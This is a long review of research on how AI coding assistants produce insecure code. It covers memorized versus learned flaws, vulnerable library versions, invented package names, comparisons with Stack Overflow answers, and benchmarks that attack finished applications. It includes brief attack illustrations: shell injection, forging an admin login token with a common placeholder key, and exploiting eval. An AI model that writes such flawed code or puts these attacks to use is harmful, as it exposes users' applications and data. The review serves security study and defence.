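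Different evidence would support each explanation. Memorized code tends to keep accidental details of the original, such as its comments and variable names. A learned pattern varies in wording and becomes more common when the training data contains more examples of it. If the model writes insecure code because it is the shortest solution, it would do so even if the training data contained no insecure file servers. The most convincing experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one on the original code and one on repaired copies, and compare their output. The chatbot test did not make this comparison.

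Path traversal is also hard to trace because the flaw is a missing check, which leaves no distinctive wording. The empty Android trust manager posed the same problem. Flaws that contain an arbitrary detail, such as an outdated name, a version number or a password, are better evidence of copying because two writers are unlikely to use the same detail by chance.

Models can memorize code. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) collected 20,000 outputs from one model and found that they contained more than 40,125 snippets that also occurred in its training data. The more often a snippet occurred in that data, the more often the model produced it. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) recovered 47% of a set of training samples from another model, but the researchers had selected those samples because they looked extractable. A more controlled comparison by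 Meeus and colleagues found that at most 1% of functions were repeated almost word for word. Memorization is therefore unlikely to be a general explanation for insecure code, but it remains a plausible one for a snippet that thousands of projects share.

Outdated library calls are better evidence of pattern learning. When maintainers replace a library function, they often mark the old one as deprecated, which tells programmers to stop using it. A deprecated call isn't necessarily insecure, but a model could hardly produce its name without having seen older code. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), Wang, Huang and colleagues collected 28,125 functions from public Python projects, each using the old or new version of one of 145 library calls. They cut off each function just before the call and had seven models, all now old, write the next line.

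Most completions used neither the old call nor the new one. Among the rest, the models chose the old call 70% to 90% of the time when the original function was outdated, but only 9% to 18% when it was current. The researchers also calculated each call's probability for the six models whose internal probabilities they could read. The old call was more probable after outdated code, and the new one after current code.

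Memorization could explain some of this. The functions were public, so the models may have seen them in training, including the calls that the researchers removed. But memorization doesn't easily explain the 9% to 18%, because the original functions in that group used the new call. In those cases, the models must have learned the old call from other code.

Whether an assistant reproduces a flaw also depends on the type of flaw. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) tested an early version of Copilot by giving it the code just before known bugs. Copilot wrote the flawed version more often than the corrected one when the bug was a missing input check (CWE-20), but it wrote the correction more often when the bug was an attempt to use a value that doesn't exist (CWE-476). The chatbots' failures on path traversal fit this finding, since that flaw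 also involves a missing input check.

Models may also write insecure code because they fail to recognize it, which would have little to do with copying. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) found that models that were worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code also wrote more vulnerable code. This is only a correlation, and a weak model may do badly at both. But if a model can't recognize a flaw, asking it for secure code is unlikely to help much, which would help explain why chatbots left path traversal in place even when the researchers asked for security.

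### Known flaws in the training data

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) checked whether The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, contains known vulnerabilities. They used a database that records the versions of files across almost all public projects. If a later version of a file came with a note that mentioned a CVE number, they counted the earlier version as vulnerable. Unlike CWE numbers, CVE numbers identify specific vulnerabilities in specific products.

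The smallest and most heavily filtered version of the collection had about 87 million files. Of these, 19,944, or about one in 4,400, had a later version that fixed a known vulnerability. The fixes mentioned 6,947 different CVE numbers. Some of the 19,944 files may not have been faulty, because a repair often changes several files at once.

However, the method misses most kinds of insecure code. More than half of the files in a sample from the filtered collection had never changed, so there was no later fix to reveal a flaw. Akhoundali and colleagues obtained CVE numbers for only two projects that contained the file-server pattern, so a search for CVE numbers would miss nearly all the others. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that they had no direct evidence that flaws in the data make a model's output less secure.

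Library versions show a closer link between old public code and what models write. Most programs depend on libraries, and a developer can specify which release of each one to install. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and told them to write a version number beside every library they used. `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, has had more than 50 releases, but 75% of the version numbers the models wrote for it were 2.31.0, which has known vulnerabilities.

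A preference for the shortest solution doesn't explain this choice, since 2.31.0 is no shorter than a safer version number. The models also tended to choose old releases, with a median release date 9 to 31 months before the end of each model's training data, as one would expect if older versions had accumulated in more public files. For most of the vulnerabilities the researchers found, the public warning also came before the training data ended, so the models had apparently learned which versions were common but not to avoid the vulnerable ones.

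Some of the wrong version numbers had never existed. Several models specified version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, an image-processing package whose real version numbers have four parts, as in 4.8.0.74. A line copied from a working program would have contained the full number, so the shared mistake seems more likely to come from a learned pattern of how version numbers usually look than from copying.

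Between 37% and 56% of the tasks involved at least one library release with a known vulnerability, depending on the model. These figures overstate the risk in ordinary use because the researchers included only libraries with a recorded vulnerability, and a program can use a vulnerable release without using its faulty part. They also filled in the newest release whenever a model gave no version. That probably explains why the most common vulnerable release in their count was Django 6.0.1, which is too recent for most of the models to have learned about. When the researchers asked for a separate list of dependencies instead, GPT-5.4 specified a version for only 6% of the libraries.

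An assistant can also pick up insecure code by searching the web while it answers. The Stack Overflow answer with the file server was still vulnerable when Akhoundali and colleagues checked it, but they have since added information about the flaw to the discussion. An assistant that retrieves the page could therefore get the code with the warning or the code alone. How often commercial assistants retrieve insecure code from live forums is hard to say. Experiments such as *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* put vulnerable code in the searchable collection on purpose, so they measure only what a model does with an insecure example.

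### When many programs share one flaw

One flaw, the empty trust manager, dominated the Android results. Models can produce the same kind of concentration without anyone copying a particular answer.

Example code often contains a *placeholder secret*, a dummy password or key that the developer should replace before releasing the program. "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 (5.7%) of the 20,656 generated applications in Invicti's collection. Several models used it, but each model also had other secrets that it used especially often. For example, GPT-5's most common key for signing login tokens was "supersecretjwt".

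The researcher demonstrated the danger on a restaurant-ordering application that GPT-5 had written. When a customer logs in, the server issues a token containing the customer's name and role, and signs it with a secret key so that nobody without the key can alter it. The researcher changed the role from "customer" to "admin", signed the token again with the key "supersecretjwt" and opened the administrator's pages. An attacker with a short list of the keys each model generates most often could try the same attack on any application.

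The 1,182 figure counts appearances of a piece of text, not successful attacks, and a developer might have replaced the key before putting the application online. Invicti also has a commercial interest, since its scanner now looks for these secrets. But *Security of LLM-generated Code* also found this pattern outside Invicti's collection, with 82 passwords, keys and similar credentials written directly into generated code. Many were keys for signing session cookies in Flask, a Python toolkit for websites.

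Invicti attributes the repeated secrets to training data. That is likely, because a random key would work equally well. But "supersecretkey" is an obvious phrase to choose, so its repetition isn't evidence that models learned it from any particular forum answer.

Models also repeat package names that don't exist. Programmers install packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a name, an attacker can register it and upload malware, and anyone who follows the model's instructions will then install it. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist.

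The five models invented 2,282 different package names, and 104 of them came from all five. Those 104, less than 5% of the list, account for 42% of the times that a model mentioned a nonexistent package (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five models. But the registries block some of the names, and attackers don't seem to have rushed to register the rest. Over about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282. At least one of those packages contained malware, while others may have come from researchers or people protecting the name.

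Churilov suggests two reasons for the shared names. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, which several companies' models then learn. Or the models may have learned the same naming habits and extended them to packages that don't follow them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character, so models could have produced many of them without ever seeing them.

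Models named nonexistent packages less often when the questions came from Stack Overflow than when a language model wrote them. Such packages made up 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions for the two sets of forum questions and 4.8% to 5.4% for the two artificial sets. This may be because the forum questions were more like the training data. If so, learning from the forum made this mistake less common.

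Such counts need careful checking. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier judged 179 of 823 package names from locally run coding models to be invented, but half of those 179 were on PyPI. One was `pil`, which resembles the name programmers use in code for the Pillow image library but is not the name they should install. A name that exists on PyPI can still be dangerous if someone registered it as a lookalike.

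In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could predict an application's flaws without seeing its code. They had six models write web applications and ran two scanners on the results. For each model, they made a table linking visible features, such as a login form or file upload, to the weaknesses the scanners often reported in the code behind them. They then used the tables to predict the weaknesses in applications they had set aside.

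With one scanner, the tables identified at least one reported weakness in 69% of the applications, compared with 10% for the same number of weaknesses chosen at random. With the other scanner, the figures were 73% and 20%. The tables also worked on types of website that the researchers had left out when making them, which would be hard to explain if a model were repeating a particular memorized program. These results are based on scanner reports, not successful attacks, although a manual check confirmed 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's.

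The researchers also used one model's table to predict another model's flaws. With the second scanner, the mismatched table covered 16 percentage points less of the reported weaknesses than the correct table did, or roughly three quarters as many. Most of the predictable weaknesses were therefore common to several models. This supports the argument in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that switching to a rival assistant adds little variety. It doesn't establish that models are more predictable than people, because Kordonsky and colleagues had no human-written applications for comparison. Programmers who learned from the same popular answers might show similar habits.

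## On the same task, is model-written code safer than a forum answer?

Since 2024, several studies have compared models' code with Stack Overflow answers to the same or similar questions. In the most detailed one, the models used recommended protections far more often than the forum's users. But the models' code had no fewer insecure patterns, and these tended to differ from the ones in the forum answers.

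### The early comparisons with ChatGPT

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, started with 1,429 Java forum answers about security, posted between 2008 and 2017. These contained 3,739 code snippets. The researchers' scanner, CodeQL, works only on Java code that compiles, and only 216 of the snippets did, even with missing libraries added. The researchers then gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, June 2023 version) the matching questions and asked for a compilable snippet each time. After they filtered its code in the same way, 108 pairs of forum and ChatGPT snippets remained.

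CodeQL reported 248 problems in ChatGPT's snippets, 18% fewer than the 302 in the forum's. A test on the totals suggested that this difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but the test treats every problem as independent, and a single forum snippet contained 24. When the researchers compared the two snippets within each pair, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.25). Slightly more of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one problem (87, compared with 83). The counts also include code-quality problems, such as files left open and lines that can never run. The paper concludes that ChatGPT produced more vulnerabilities than the forum, which contradicts its own totals.

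The kinds of problem are more informative than the totals. ChatGPT's code and the forum's code shared 16 of 25 weakness types, but only a quarter of the individual problems occurred in both snippets of a pair. ChatGPT's code had fewer findings for weak cryptographic algorithms (95 compared with 122) but more for hard-coded passwords or keys (36 compared with 20). The forum's code had 16 findings for misuse of a random number generator, and ChatGPT's had none. These results are dated, because the comparison used GPT-3.5 and forum answers that were already at least six years old.

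*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison in which ChatGPT's answers to privacy questions were about as accurate as forum answers (71% versus 74%).

In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) gave 100 forum questions about encrypting data in Java to GPT-3.5. Only three of its first replies were free of security violations. When the researchers asked for a "secure" solution, it gave 42 replies without violations, and it corrected 26 more after they asked about the specific insecure lines.

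This experiment measured how often the model repeated insecure code from a question, and at first it repeated almost every flaw. Despite the title, the experiment can't show which source is safer, because the researchers chose only posts that already had a violation in the question or the accepted answer.

Firouzi and Ghafari also used strict rules. They counted any use of CBC mode as a violation, even with a fresh random starting value, because CBC alone doesn't detect tampering. Of the 32 replies that were still insecure at the end, 30 had this problem, alone or with others. A more lenient rule would therefore have given a much better final result, but getting that result still required someone who already knew which lines to ask about.

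A model could follow modern advice and still write a bad program. In one reply, when the researchers asked for secure encryption without hard-coded secrets, ChatGPT chose a good encryption mode but kept a fixed salt, "deliciously salty", and a hard-coded password. It also made the key by joining the salt, username and password into one string, so the username "user1" with the password "password" gave the same key as "user" with "1password".

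### Risky functions in C

In *Human vs AI*, Lee, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. They used only forum questions posted after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers, and the human answers were recent. They took the original version of 113 accepted answers and had each model answer each question three times.

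They then counted calls to functions that secure-coding guides warn about, such as `strcpy`, which copies text into a region of memory without checking that it fits. Three scanners identified the calls that looked unsafe. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Source | Programs | Risky calls | Unsafe share of risky calls | Unsafe calls per program | Unsafe calls per 100 lines |
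|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 113 | 57 | 54% | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 339 | 917 | 34% | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 339 | 811 | 42% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 339 | 651 | 44% | 0.85 | 1.2 |

The models handled risky functions more carefully than the forum's users did, but called them so much more often that each program contained over three times as many unsafe calls as a forum answer. Most of that difference comes from length. The researchers asked the models for complete programs, whereas forum users could answer with a fragment. Per 100 lines, all four sources were about equally unsafe.

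A developer who copies a 26-line forum answer still has to write the rest of the program, which may also need risky calls. The table can't show how many of those calls would be unsafe, so it doesn't establish which finished program would be safer.

### Thirty-one tasks and nine models

In July 2026, Rashidi made a broader comparison in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, covering 31 programming tasks, including storing passwords, querying databases and accepting file uploads. Some tasks were repeated in several languages. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote 411 programs. Rashidi also searched Stack Overflow for each task and kept the largest block of code from answers with a positive score, which gave 117 human-written snippets.

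Each task has its own list of secure and insecure patterns. A program searches the code for the text that usually indicates each one and calculates a score:

**Score = (secure patterns adopted ÷ secure patterns defined) − (insecure patterns present ÷ insecure patterns defined)**

For password storage, the three secure patterns are a deliberately slow hash, a salt and a comparison that doesn't leak information through its timing. The one insecure pattern is a fast hash such as MD5. Code with a slow hash and a salt but an ordinary comparison scores 2/3 − 0 = 0.67, while code that only calls MD5 scores 0 − 1 = −1.

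The models averaged 0.40 and the forum answers 0.12. All seven models with at least 30 programs scored above the forum, from 0.26 to 0.62, so the lead didn't depend on one unusually good model. The other two models contributed only five programs in total.

The results differed sharply by task:

| Task | Pattern | Forum answers | Model programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store a password (Python) | Slow hash (secure) | 1 of 6 | 15 of 15 |
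| Query a database (Python) | Parameterized query (secure) | 4 of 8 | 13 of 14 |
| Query a database (Python) | User's text joined into the query (insecure) | 2 of 8 | 0 of 14 |
| Set up a session cookie (Python) | Secret key written into the code (insecure) | 0 of 3 | 11 of 14 |
| Set up a login (Java, Spring) | Client secret written into the code (insecure) | 0 of 8 | 5 of 12 |
| Run a shell command (Python) | Command passed through the shell (insecure) | 1 of 7 | 5 of 12 |
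| Fetch a user's URL (Python) | No check on the address (insecure) | 0 of 2 | 6 of 12 |

A parameterized query sends the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. The models nearly always used this method in Python. When verifying login tokens, they were more likely than forum users to specify the permitted signing algorithm and to check whether the token had expired.

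Shell commands were a weakness. The shell is the program that interprets typed commands, and it gives some characters a special meaning. If a developer builds a command by adding a filename that a user supplied, the user can include a second command in the name:

```python
# Insecure: the shell interprets the filename
subprocess.run("wc -l " + filename, shell=True)

# Safe: the filename can only be a filename
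subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", filename])
```

With the insecure version, the "filename" `a.txt; rm notes.txt` counts the lines in one file and deletes another.

Fetching a URL is dangerous because the server makes the request. A user who enters an address inside the company's private network may receive a page they couldn't have reached directly. Half of the models' programs fetched the address without any check that Rashidi's patterns could detect.

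### Why models fail in different places

Rashidi's explanation is that models write complete programs and fill in every value. A forum answer about session cookies may show one line and leave the reader to supply the secret key. A model writes the whole application, which needs a key to run, so it fills in a placeholder such as "your-secret-key".

The study contains good evidence for this account. When the task was to load a secret, all 12 model-written programs read it from the environment or a secret store, as security guides recommend. When the task was about something else, the same group of models wrote secrets into the code. They had evidently learned the recommended practice but didn't apply it to a detail the request hadn't mentioned.

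Both studies found more hard-coded secrets in model code than in forum code. The experiments may have encouraged this, because Rashidi gave the models a standing instruction to write a single complete solution, and Hamer and colleagues asked ChatGPT for code that would compile. A developer who asks only for the missing line may get fewer secrets.

Filling every slot doesn't explain the unchecked URLs, because there the model left out a check. Rashidi suggests that the models did this because the prompt didn't mention the danger and the program worked without the check. One model's program, though, included a comment advising developers to validate addresses "in production" and then fetched the address without validating it.

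A second experiment suggests that models are better at replacing a bad call than at adding a missing check. Rashidi gave models 21 short programs, each with a known vulnerability, and told them to fix it. Of the 131 repairs, 77% both removed the insecure pattern and added the expected secure one. The models repaired 27 of 28 unsafe database queries, which only required replacing the query with a parameterized one. They repaired only 6 of 13 path traversal flaws, which required adding a check on the path. In 16% of all repairs, they removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one, so a scanner that looked only for the old pattern would have reported the code as clean.

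The forum's weaknesses are probably due more to age. Highly rated answers often predate current advice, and people keep finding them because of their votes. Two of the forum answers printed in the paper use Python 2, which its maintainers stopped supporting in 2020. The models were trained on newer material as well.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The averages combine two separate results, recalculated here from Rashidi's published rates for the 21 tasks that had both kinds of sample. The models adopted about 60% of the listed secure patterns, compared with 21% for the forum answers. But the models' code also contained more of the insecure patterns, about 22% compared with 10%. Half of the models' figure comes from hard-coded secrets, and without them it would be about 11%, roughly the same as the forum's.

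So the models score higher only because they add more protections. That is a real advantage, because a missing protection can be as dangerous as a bad call. But *r*, the share of a source's code that is insecure, could be higher or lower for the models than for forum answers, depending on whether code with missing protections counts as insecure.

More complete code has more room for both the good and the bad patterns that determine the score. The models' programs averaged 50 lines, and the forum's snippets averaged 14. A snippet that contains none of the listed patterns scores 0. On the Python session-cookie task, the forum's three answers scored 0 because they contained no hard-coded key and none of the three recommended cookie protections. The models scored lower, averaging −0.14, although most of their programs used at least one of those protections. A program with all three protections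 and a hard-coded key would score 0, the same as the forum's answers.

The password result is also less decisive than it looks. Of the six forum answers, one used a slow hash and one used a fast hash. At least four used neither, and some of those may have answered a different question, because Rashidi found the forum answers by searching for a topic. Hamer and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used the same question for the model and the forum.

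Some other comparisons have few or no forum answers behind them. Ten of the 31 tasks had none, including every password and database task in JavaScript and Go. One of the ten was a web-page design task that the study scored on matters such as layout. Leaving out these ten lowers the models' average only from 0.40 to 0.38, so they don't explain the gap. But the comparison for fetching URLs relies on two forum answers, and the one for serving a file by name relies on a single answer. Even for Python database queries, chance could explain why both unsafe queries came from the forum. If the two had been scattered at random among the 22 samples, this would have happened about 12% of the time.

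Searching for text is also a crude way to judge security. In the Go file-upload task, 8 of the 12 model programs matched the pattern for cleaning up the filename and 8 matched the pattern for using it raw, so at least four counted as both safe and unsafe. The list for login tokens has no check for hard-coded secrets, so one program that the paper presents as a good example loses no points for signing tokens with "your-secret-key", the kind of guessable key that Invicti's researcher exploited. Rashidi says that the scores measure which patterns the code contains and can't certify any program as secure.

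The paper's text also contradicts its tables on wildcard cross-origin settings. A browser normally stops a page on one website from reading another site's responses. A service can exempt particular websites from this rule, or use a wildcard to exempt all of them. A wildcard is harmless for public data but can expose private data. According to the text, forum answers used wildcards more often than models did, but the overall table shows 25% for the forum and 32% for the models.

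The conflict comes from differences between languages. In Python, 4 of 8 forum answers used a wildcard, compared with 2 of 15 model programs. In JavaScript and Go, model programs used one more often, in 11 of 26 cases compared with 2 of 16 forum answers. The text is therefore right only about Python. Even there, the paper's example of the safer practice is a model program that allows every website and recommends a restriction only in a comment.

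### A different human baseline

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared model-written code with human code from GitHub projects instead of forum answers. They collected 787,562 functions and gave the functions' written descriptions to three families of older models, including ChatGPT. Each model wrote its own version of each function, and the researchers scanned the human and model versions with Semgrep.

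In Java, the scanner flagged 3.0% of the human functions and 6.1% to 19.6% of the models', depending on the model. In Python, it flagged 5.6% of the human functions and 5.7% to 8.0% of the models'. The models' functions were only about half as long as the human ones, so length can't explain their higher rates. In C, the flagged shares were closer, and the human code had the most high-severity findings, mainly because of possible buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a memory area.

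These results don't contradict Rashidi's, because code in a GitHub project differs from a forum answer. The project's developers may have reviewed and repaired the code, and checks elsewhere in the project may make a function safe. The models were given only a description. Model-written code can therefore look safer than old forum answers and less safe than the code in established projects.

Two weaknesses from Rashidi's study appeared again at this much larger scale. In Python, the scanner flagged possible command injection 2,243 times in human code and 13,419 times in ChatGPT's. In Java, it flagged hard-coded credentials 784 times in human code and between 901 and 5,199 times in the models' code. For database queries in Python, the counts were nearly equal. The models' lead on that task may therefore reflect the age of the forum's answers more than any special skill.

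### What a fair comparison would need

The right forum sample depends on the purpose of the comparison. A comparison meant to help developers choose between a search engine and an assistant today should include old answers, because developers will often find them, and should weight answers by how often people copy them. A study of whether people or models write safer code should use answers from the same period, as Lee and colleagues did. Rashidi's sample doesn't quite fit either purpose, because it includes old answers but doesn't weight answers by popularity.

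Both kinds of study would have to compare finished programs. Researchers could give developers the same unfinished application and either a forum answer or a model's reply to the same question. The developers would then finish the application, adding any keys, settings and checks that the forum answer had left out. This would resemble Acar and colleagues' Android experiment, with an assistant among the permitted sources. It would also show whether developers replace the placeholder secrets.

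The researchers would then need to test whether each program works and attack the ones that do. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes one such test, BaxBench, which runs real attacks on complete server programs that models have written. The forum comparisons have mostly relied on scanners or text patterns, and a larger sample doesn't make up for the lack of such tests. Toran, Ballin and colleagues (2026) put more than 10,000 cybersecurity questions from Stack Overflow to five models, but used three static scanners to find flaws in the models' code and the forum's.

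The choice of models matters too. Rashidi tested none of the widely used closed commercial assistants, and Improta and colleagues' main comparison used older models. Recent human answers may be even harder to find, since *Do LLMs Consider Security?* notes that activity on Stack Overflow has fallen considerably since ChatGPT appeared. Lee and colleagues had only 113 usable answers in C, even though it is one of the most widely used languages.

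## How often is assistant-written code insecure in current tests and in shipped software?

GitHub Copilot was new in 2021 and mostly completed the line or function a programmer had started. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave it 89 unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create a known weakness. Copilot's suggestions produced 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable.

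Later studies often start from that 40%, but it isn't an estimate for ordinary programming. The researchers chose situations that invited mistakes, covering 18 types of weakness. They looked for weaknesses mainly with static analysis and didn't test whether the code did its job, so an assistant could have improved its score by writing harmless code that didn't work.

Assistants now write whole applications, and researchers increasingly test them by running the finished program, checking that it works and then attacking it.

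### Attacking a finished application

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write complete backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server and answer requests. Each model had to write backends for 28 applications in each of 14 frameworks (toolkits for building web applications), for a total of 392 tasks in six programming languages.

One of the applications is a calculator that receives a calculation as text and returns the result. A quick way to write it in Python is to pass the text to `eval`, which runs any text as Python code. This calculator gives the right answer to `2 + 3`, but it will also run code that deletes files. A test can simulate an attack by sending code that creates a file and then checking whether the file exists.

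The researchers preferred attacks to scanners partly because scanners work better in some languages and frameworks than in others. Their attacks only send web requests to the application or inspect the files and database it leaves behind, so the same attack can be run in all 14 frameworks. In February 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, completed 35% of tasks with a program that worked and resisted every attack. Across the models, attacks succeeded on about half of the working programs.

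Experts wrote those attacks by hand, which took about three hours per application. *AutoBaxBuilder* (Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) automated most of the work to produce a successor, AutoBaxBench. GPT-5 first invents an application that would be easy to attack if written carelessly. It then writes a specification of the requests the application must accept and the responses it must give. Four models then write sample versions.

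GPT-5 then writes the functional tests, and the system runs them on the samples. If a sample fails, either the sample or the test could be wrong, so GPT-5 checks both against the specification and corrects the faulty one. The system discards the application if no sample passes every test after these corrections.

The system then tests each exploit on two versions of the same code and keeps the exploit only if it succeeds against the insecure version and fails against the secure one. GPT-5 makes the second version by repairing a vulnerable sample or adding the weakness to a secure one. It works from a description of the weakness, without seeing the exploit's code. For path traversal, the exploit has to retrieve a random string planted on the server, as in Akhoundali and colleagues' attacks.

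AutoBaxBench has 560 tasks, covering 40 applications in each of the 14 frameworks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, did best. Its programs passed all the functional tests in 83% of tasks and also resisted every exploit in 36% of tasks. At least one exploit succeeded against about 57% of its working programs (1 − 36/83). On the ten largest applications, it wrote working programs just as often, but only 25% of its programs both worked and were secure.

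These percentages depend heavily on how many attacks the testers try. The same model scored 60% on the original BaxBench, where it wrote working programs about as often (81%). When von Arx and colleagues ran both sets of exploits on the same programs, the new set flagged more than twice as many as insecure. They checked all 71 new exploits by hand and found only one unsound, so most of the additional flaws are probably real. But the new set missed 164 programs that the old one caught, mostly because it didn't test for passwords stored as plain text.

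Coding agents look much safer when results are reported as the share of tests passed rather than the share of applications that are secure. Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, build the same web application and then ran 33 exploit tests on the results. The applications passed 92% to 96% of the tests in one framework and 73% to 75% in another, which provides fewer automatic protections. Under BaxBench's rule, an application that resisted 31 of 33 attacks would still count as insecure.

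### Adding a feature to an existing project

Most professional programming involves changing existing software. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features in open-source Python projects. A human developer had written each feature with a security flaw that was later fixed.

The researchers took the version of the project from just before the fix and had an agent delete the feature's code. Another agent wrote a request for the feature that described what it should do but did not mention the security risk. The agent under test then had to add the feature to the project. The projects averaged 236,000 lines of code. To score the agent's work, the researchers ran the project's functional tests and the security tests that had come with the human fix. They read all the security tests and rewrote any that would have rejected a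 different but equally secure solution.

One task came from Django, a Python framework. The missing function compares the password a visitor types with the stored hash. If the account has no usable password, the secure version still performs a dummy check so that the reply takes about as long as usual. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a function that returned immediately in this case. Logins still worked, but an attacker who timed the replies could find out which usernames existed.

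The best agent in the study produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but that code was also secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79% of its working solutions failed the security tests. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks with working, secure code to only 15.1%.

The scores can't show that agents are worse than people, because Zhao and colleagues selected only features that human developers had gotten wrong at some point. A human baseline would require different developers to attempt the same tasks without knowing about the flaws.

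*SecRepoBench* (Dilgren, Chiniya and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller kind of change, in which a model or agent fills in missing code within an existing project. It also used functional and security tests, and the results suggested that it was the hardest benchmark of its type at the time.

### Are newer models better?

Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, runs an extended version of SusVibes and publishes the scores. This version has 200 tasks, but the company excludes some from the scores because their tests require details that an agent is very unlikely to guess. The published counts imply that 179 tasks remain.

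The table combines earlier results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with the September 2026 results in Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last two columns are calculated from those scores.

| Agent | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 87% |
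| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2% | 80% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 57% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 64% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% | 70% |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 58% |

The newest models in the table write safer code than the oldest. Part of the rise in the "works and is secure" column comes from models getting better at programming, since code has to work before it counts as secure. But the insecure share of working code also fell, from 87% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 57% with Fable 5.1.

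The number of insecure working solutions per 100 requests rose from about 39 with Sonnet 4 to about 50 with Fable 5.1. Sonnet 4's count was lower because it failed outright on more than half of the tasks. Acar and colleagues' Android experiment had a similar result, in which developers using Stack Overflow produced working but insecure code where they would otherwise have failed. A developer whose agent fails will usually try again or write the code another way, so the insecure share of working code is the fairer comparison, and it favours the newer models.

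One of Fable 5.1's successes was a task to let users view the error log in Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The log can contain sensitive information, and the original developer had served it as an ordinary file. According to Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, the agent read the project's code, found that such files bypass the login check, and created a page that required a login. No other agent on the company's leaderboard had solved this task securely.

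Small differences between the leading scores mean little because each agent attempted each of the 179 tasks only once. Chance alone could move a score near 37% by about 7 percentage points in either direction. Fable 5.1's score is 36.9% in Compagna (2026), *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, a difference of one task. The software around the model also affects the score. Endor Labs measured an earlier version, Fable 5, at 29% secure in the Cursor agent but 19.0% in Claude Code.

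Scoring mistakes have also occurred. In one case, the grading program allowed up to three failed tests, so it accepted a solution that failed two, including the required security test. Endor Labs found this error itself and planned to use a corrected dataset for later runs.

The company makes a bigger adjustment for fixes that are already public. It doesn't count a solution if it concludes that the agent recovered the fix from its training data, the project's history or the web. This lowered Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%. If those solutions had counted, Opus 5 would have ranked first. Excluding them makes sense in a test of how agents handle unfamiliar problems, but they are relevant to how patterns spread because they show that models can reproduce public fixes as well as public flaws.

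Reports that use scanners are less encouraging. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites a report by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests and newer, larger models did no better. Surikov also gave four Claude models 26 short Python tasks and ran two scanners on the results. The scanners flagged nothing in Opus 4.8's code 54% of the time, compared with 47% for Sonnet 4.6, 35% for its successor, Sonnet 5, and 31% for Haiku 4.5.

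Some of this disagreement comes from the reports' dates. In April 2026, Endor Labs also reported, based on tests, that agents were "not getting better at writing safe code", but its September results contradict that. The reports also measure different things. Surikov's scanners count suspicious code whether or not the program works. The comparison of Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 covers only one pair of models on 26 tasks.

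Scanners can also miss entire classes of flaw. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) searched 3,500 AI-written programs for weaknesses and flagged 55.8% of them. For some flaws they used a *solver*, a program that looks for numbers that make a formula true. For example, suppose a C program reserves memory for n whole numbers of 4 bytes each, and the computer stores the total in 32 bits, which can hold values up to 2³² − 1. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the total is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes and may write more than a billion numbers into them.

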